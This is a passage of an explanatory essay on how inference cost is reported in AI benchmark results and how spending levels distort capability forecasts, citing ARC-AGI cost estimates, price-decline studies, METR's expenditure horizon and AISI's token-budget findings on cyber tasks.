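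Reruns can also complicate a cost figure. To get their scores of about 99% and 95% on the public games, the team first played all the games with one model. They then used a stronger model or a higher effort setting to replay any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. The cost of such a result has to include both rounds. The team reported these scores itself, and ARC Prize has not verified them.

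### How often papers report cost

Many well-known benchmark papers may not report cost. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks without agents. They began after finding two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark. They couldn't decide which report to cite because the scores came from different harnesses.

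Each paper received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas: the benchmark version, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed inference cost in any form.

The sample is small, and one person scored it in a single pass. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor's usual source failed to load, so the auditor scored them from the abstract and the code repository and could have missed a cost figure in the body of either paper. Some of the papers also predate the reasoning models that made inference costs vary so much. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2. The audit is decent evidence that cost reporting was uncommon in these papers, but it can't show how common it is now.

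Moghadasi and Ghaderi also suspect that cost affects which tasks researchers run. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model. Researchers sensibly test on a subset, but some don't say so or explain how they chose it. A reader may then compare scores from different sets of tasks.

### What to include in a cost report

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for input tokens, output tokens, tool calls, elapsed time and the dollar cost at a stated rate. The cases above suggest a slightly longer list:

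- The number of tasks, and how the testers chose them if they didn't use the full set.
- Input and output tokens, listed separately.
- The price of each kind of token, its date, and whether it is the model's own price or one borrowed from another model.
- The date of the run, because providers sometimes put a new model behind an old name.
- The number of samples per task and the rule for combining them.
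- The reasoning effort, along with the tokens actually used, since the names of settings mean different things at different companies.
- The harness and its version, including what the model can remember between steps.
- Charges for tools, and the time per task.
- Failed, abandoned and repeated runs, with their costs.

Failed runs can distort a cost-per-task figure. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as wrong if a model doesn't produce a full set of outputs. A run that stops early may then look cheap per task because the model never attempted some of them. If testers leave out a crashed run and report only the successful rerun, the figure will understate the cost for anyone who has to pay for both.

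ARC Prize's table for o3-preview does fairly well against this list. It gives the tasks, total tokens, samples and dollar costs, the time per task for two of the four runs, and dated notes on the borrowed prices. A reader can use it to reprice the runs but couldn't repeat them, because it doesn't separate input from output tokens or give the rule for combining samples.

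## What cost figures change in capability forecasts

People who forecast AI progress often extend the trend in the best benchmark scores of the past few years. Those scores have risen partly because developers build better models and partly because they spend more on running them. These two trends may not continue at the same rate, and forecasters can't tell from scores alone how much each contributed.

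On many benchmarks, the score rises by about the same number of points each time spending rises tenfold. As a rough model,

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(cost per task),

where *a* is the score at $1 per task and *b* is the number of points that a tenfold increase in spending adds. Suppose *b* is 5, roughly what o3-preview gained per tenfold increase in tokens, and better models raise *a* by 6 points a year. If developers also spend ten times as much per task each year, top scores rise by 11 points a year. Once spending stops growing, they rise by only 6. A forecaster who extended the old line for three more years would end up 15 points too high.

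Spending can't grow like that for long. At ten times a year, $5 per task becomes $5,000 in three years.

### How often developers can repeat the o3 jump

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *o3, Oh My* (2024), applied this reasoning to o3 soon after OpenAI announced it. Jason Wei of OpenAI had pointed out that o3 came only three months after o1, the company's first reasoning model, and took this as a sign of how fast progress would now be. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing but o3 before safety testing.

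Mowshowitz also thought that much of the improvement came from spending over $1,000 to run o3 on a task, and wrote that "you can't pull that trick that many more times in a row." Prices would fall, and o3 was clearly more efficient than o1, but few tasks justify a slow query that costs $10,000 or more, especially if the answer may be wrong. Mowshowitz expected the next jump of this size to take substantially longer, unless o3 sped up AI research.

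The ARC-AGI results support only part of this. o1 had scored 30.7%, and o3-preview scored 75.7% in its smaller run, which is currently estimated to have cost about $27 per task. Only the last 12 points required the larger run, which cost more than $1,000 per task.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, had raised a related concern about charts that show cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the cost by ten. Along a straight line on such a chart, each equal gain in score costs ten times as much as the one before, even though the line looks like steady progress. A new model may just be further along the same line. If it lies above the line, it gets a better score for the same money, which is a higher *a* in the formula.

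o3-preview at first appeared to lie above the line for the o1 models. Then ARC Prize raised its estimate of the smaller run from $20 to $200 per task, using a price borrowed from another model. On the revised chart, Ord (2025) found o3-preview barely above the o1 trend, and thought that its training on ARC-AGI puzzles could easily explain the difference. Ord was now less impressed by o3 and more impressed by the small model o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and did break the trend.

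ARC Prize has since cut its estimate to about $27, which puts o3-preview almost back where it was on Ord's first chart. So the April 2025 conclusion no longer holds, at least on price. Training on ARC-AGI puzzles may still explain the gain. But the version of o3 that OpenAI later released was not directly trained on them, and at medium effort it still beat o1 by 22 points. Ord noted that this was about half of o3-preview's gain, at a much lower cost. This suggests a good part of the jump came from a better model.

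### How fast prices fall

When Ord first complained about o3's cost, many people replied that the price would soon come down. Ord checked in April 2025 and found that the estimate had gone up tenfold. By the end of that year, though, their prediction had come true. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, while o3-preview's larger run had scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560.

That is about a 390-fold fall in price in a year, but the figure depends heavily on the starting price. Using ARC Prize's two earlier estimates for the larger run, the fall would be about 290-fold or 2,900-fold. Making 1,024 attempts at every puzzle was also an extravagant way to get a high score, so this comparison probably exaggerates how fast prices fall in general.

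In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated more systematically how the price of a given benchmark score changed over time. They took scores and token counts from the research group Epoch AI and multiplied the tokens by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took the old prices from archived pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, from April 2024 to November 2025. For the estimate, they used only models that were on the Pareto frontier at the time.

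| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. For the other two benchmarks, the fall is large but much smaller than some earlier estimates, which were as high as 1,000 times a year. One reason is that Gundlach and colleagues counted the cost of the whole benchmark run. A reasoning model may have a lower price per token and still cost more to run, because it generates many more tokens.

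The price of reaching a given score fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by a factor of 31 a year for the top group of scores and by a factor of 1.7 for the bottom group. A forecaster who applies one rate to every capability will therefore misjudge prices for both high and low scores.

The researchers looked at open-weight models to find out how much of the fall came from better methods. Anyone can run these models, so providers have to sell them close to cost. After the researchers also allowed for cheaper hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained. They attribute this remainder to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data.

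Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by between 3 and 18 times a year, depending on the benchmark. This can happen even while the price of inference falls. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold, but one more point at the top takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Falling prices make last year's best score affordable, as the people who replied to Ord expected, but Mowshowitz was concerned about the cost of reaching the next one.

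The researchers also estimated how fast scores would have risen at a constant price. They measured scores in log-odds, where a rise of 1 multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The best GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.00 a year, while the rise at a constant price was 0.68 for the models that offered the best value. A score of 50% would reach 73% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, the best scores rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores at a constant price, so the effect of spending varies a lot between benchmarks.

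The GPQA-Diamond result is less certain than it looks. The trend didn't change when the researchers controlled for price among only the record-setting models, but there were just seven of them, too few to draw a strong conclusion either way.

### Measures built on score curves

A score curve gives a system's score at every level of spending, and forecasters can summarise it in several ways:

- **Score at fixed expenditure** is the score that a system reaches on a set budget.
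- **Expenditure at fixed score** is the least a user must spend to reach a set score. The price declines above are changes in this number.
- **Returns to expenditure** are the gain in score from spending more, such as the points per tenfold increase.
- **Expenditure horizon** is the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as a person with the same amount of money.

These measures can rank the same two systems differently. Here are two invented systems and a person, with the share of a job that each completes:

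| Budget | System A | System B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| $10 | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| $100 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 75% | 75% |

A gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in spending, and B gains 15. A is 10 points ahead at $10 but 10 points behind at $1,000. Reaching 50% costs $1 with A and about $22 with B, while reaching 70% costs $10,000 with A and about $460 with B. The expenditure horizon, the spending level at which the person catches up, is about $316 for A and $1,000 for B.

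A benchmark with a $10 limit would rank A first, and a forecaster who saw only that result would miss the system with more room to improve. ARC Prize's charts help a little because they connect one model's results at different reasoning efforts. But users could often spend more than the highest effort setting does.

The evaluation organisation METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 and applied it to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then worked on code that people had already heavily optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

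At METR's rate, $3,300 of a person's work yields about 1.3% of extra speed, so even the best model was better value than a person only for the first small improvement. METR stressed that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizons depend directly on it. If people are twice as expensive as METR estimated, the agents look better at every budget.

### When a small budget hides a capability

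A company that wants to know what AI will soon do cheaply should look at benchmark scores achieved on a modest budget. Those scores can mislead someone assessing risks, because a criminal group or a government may spend far more than the tester did.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how token budgets affect models' success on hacking tasks, as described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of its tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker wouldn't need to be especially well funded. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that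 could take it past a threshold in a risk assessment.

Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the same idea as cost-of-pass. On hard tasks, cost per success is very high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the low point is sensible for many users. But an attacker with a valuable target might pay more per success, so that budget isn't a safe upper limit for a risk assessment.

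McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether larger inference budgets help on tasks other than hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. When a model's earlier work grew too long, the harness summarised it, and models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right and five times without it.

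The researchers compared scores at the budget that testers typically use, taking the upper end where there was a range, with scores at a larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
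| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Software evaluations already use large budgets, which helps explain the small gains there. On HealthBench, by contrast, using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems, and gains on each of the top two benchmarks varied widely.

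Some of the improvement also came from having several guesses. A task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when models learned whether they were right and 9 points when they didn't. The first condition is more realistic for cyber risk, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, than for medical questions, where the person asking usually can't tell whether an answer is right.

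Newer models improved in capability as well as token efficiency. They solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, including AISI's hacking tasks, and solved them more reliably on five. They used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. In the formula above, *b* can rise as well as *a*. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range.

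### Budgets and doubling times

Many forecasts now rely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its hacking tasks and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a February estimate that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

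AISI chose the limit knowing that it makes models look weaker. Using the same limit for every model keeps results comparable. Without a limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon, because it had too few long tasks for them to fail.

A fixed token budget also changes the trend. Longer tasks take more tokens, so the budget cuts them off first, and newer models are the ones that could have finished them. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared time horizons at budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in the year.

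For models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An exponential trend that doubles every five months would double about every three months if it were 60% steeper. Over a year, that is the difference between about fivefold and fourteenfold growth. Two forecasters using the same models and tasks could disagree by that much if they chose different token limits.

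METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, at a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimated that these horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It included a forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of computing budgets. Like Mowshowitz's argument about o3, the forecast assumes that developers can increase one kind of spending quickly only for a while. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

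In its original time-horizon work, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. This avoids cutting off long tasks, but a newer model can use more tokens than an older one if the extra tokens help it. The resulting trend can reflect higher spending as well as better models, and a forecaster would need the cost of each model's runs to separate the two.
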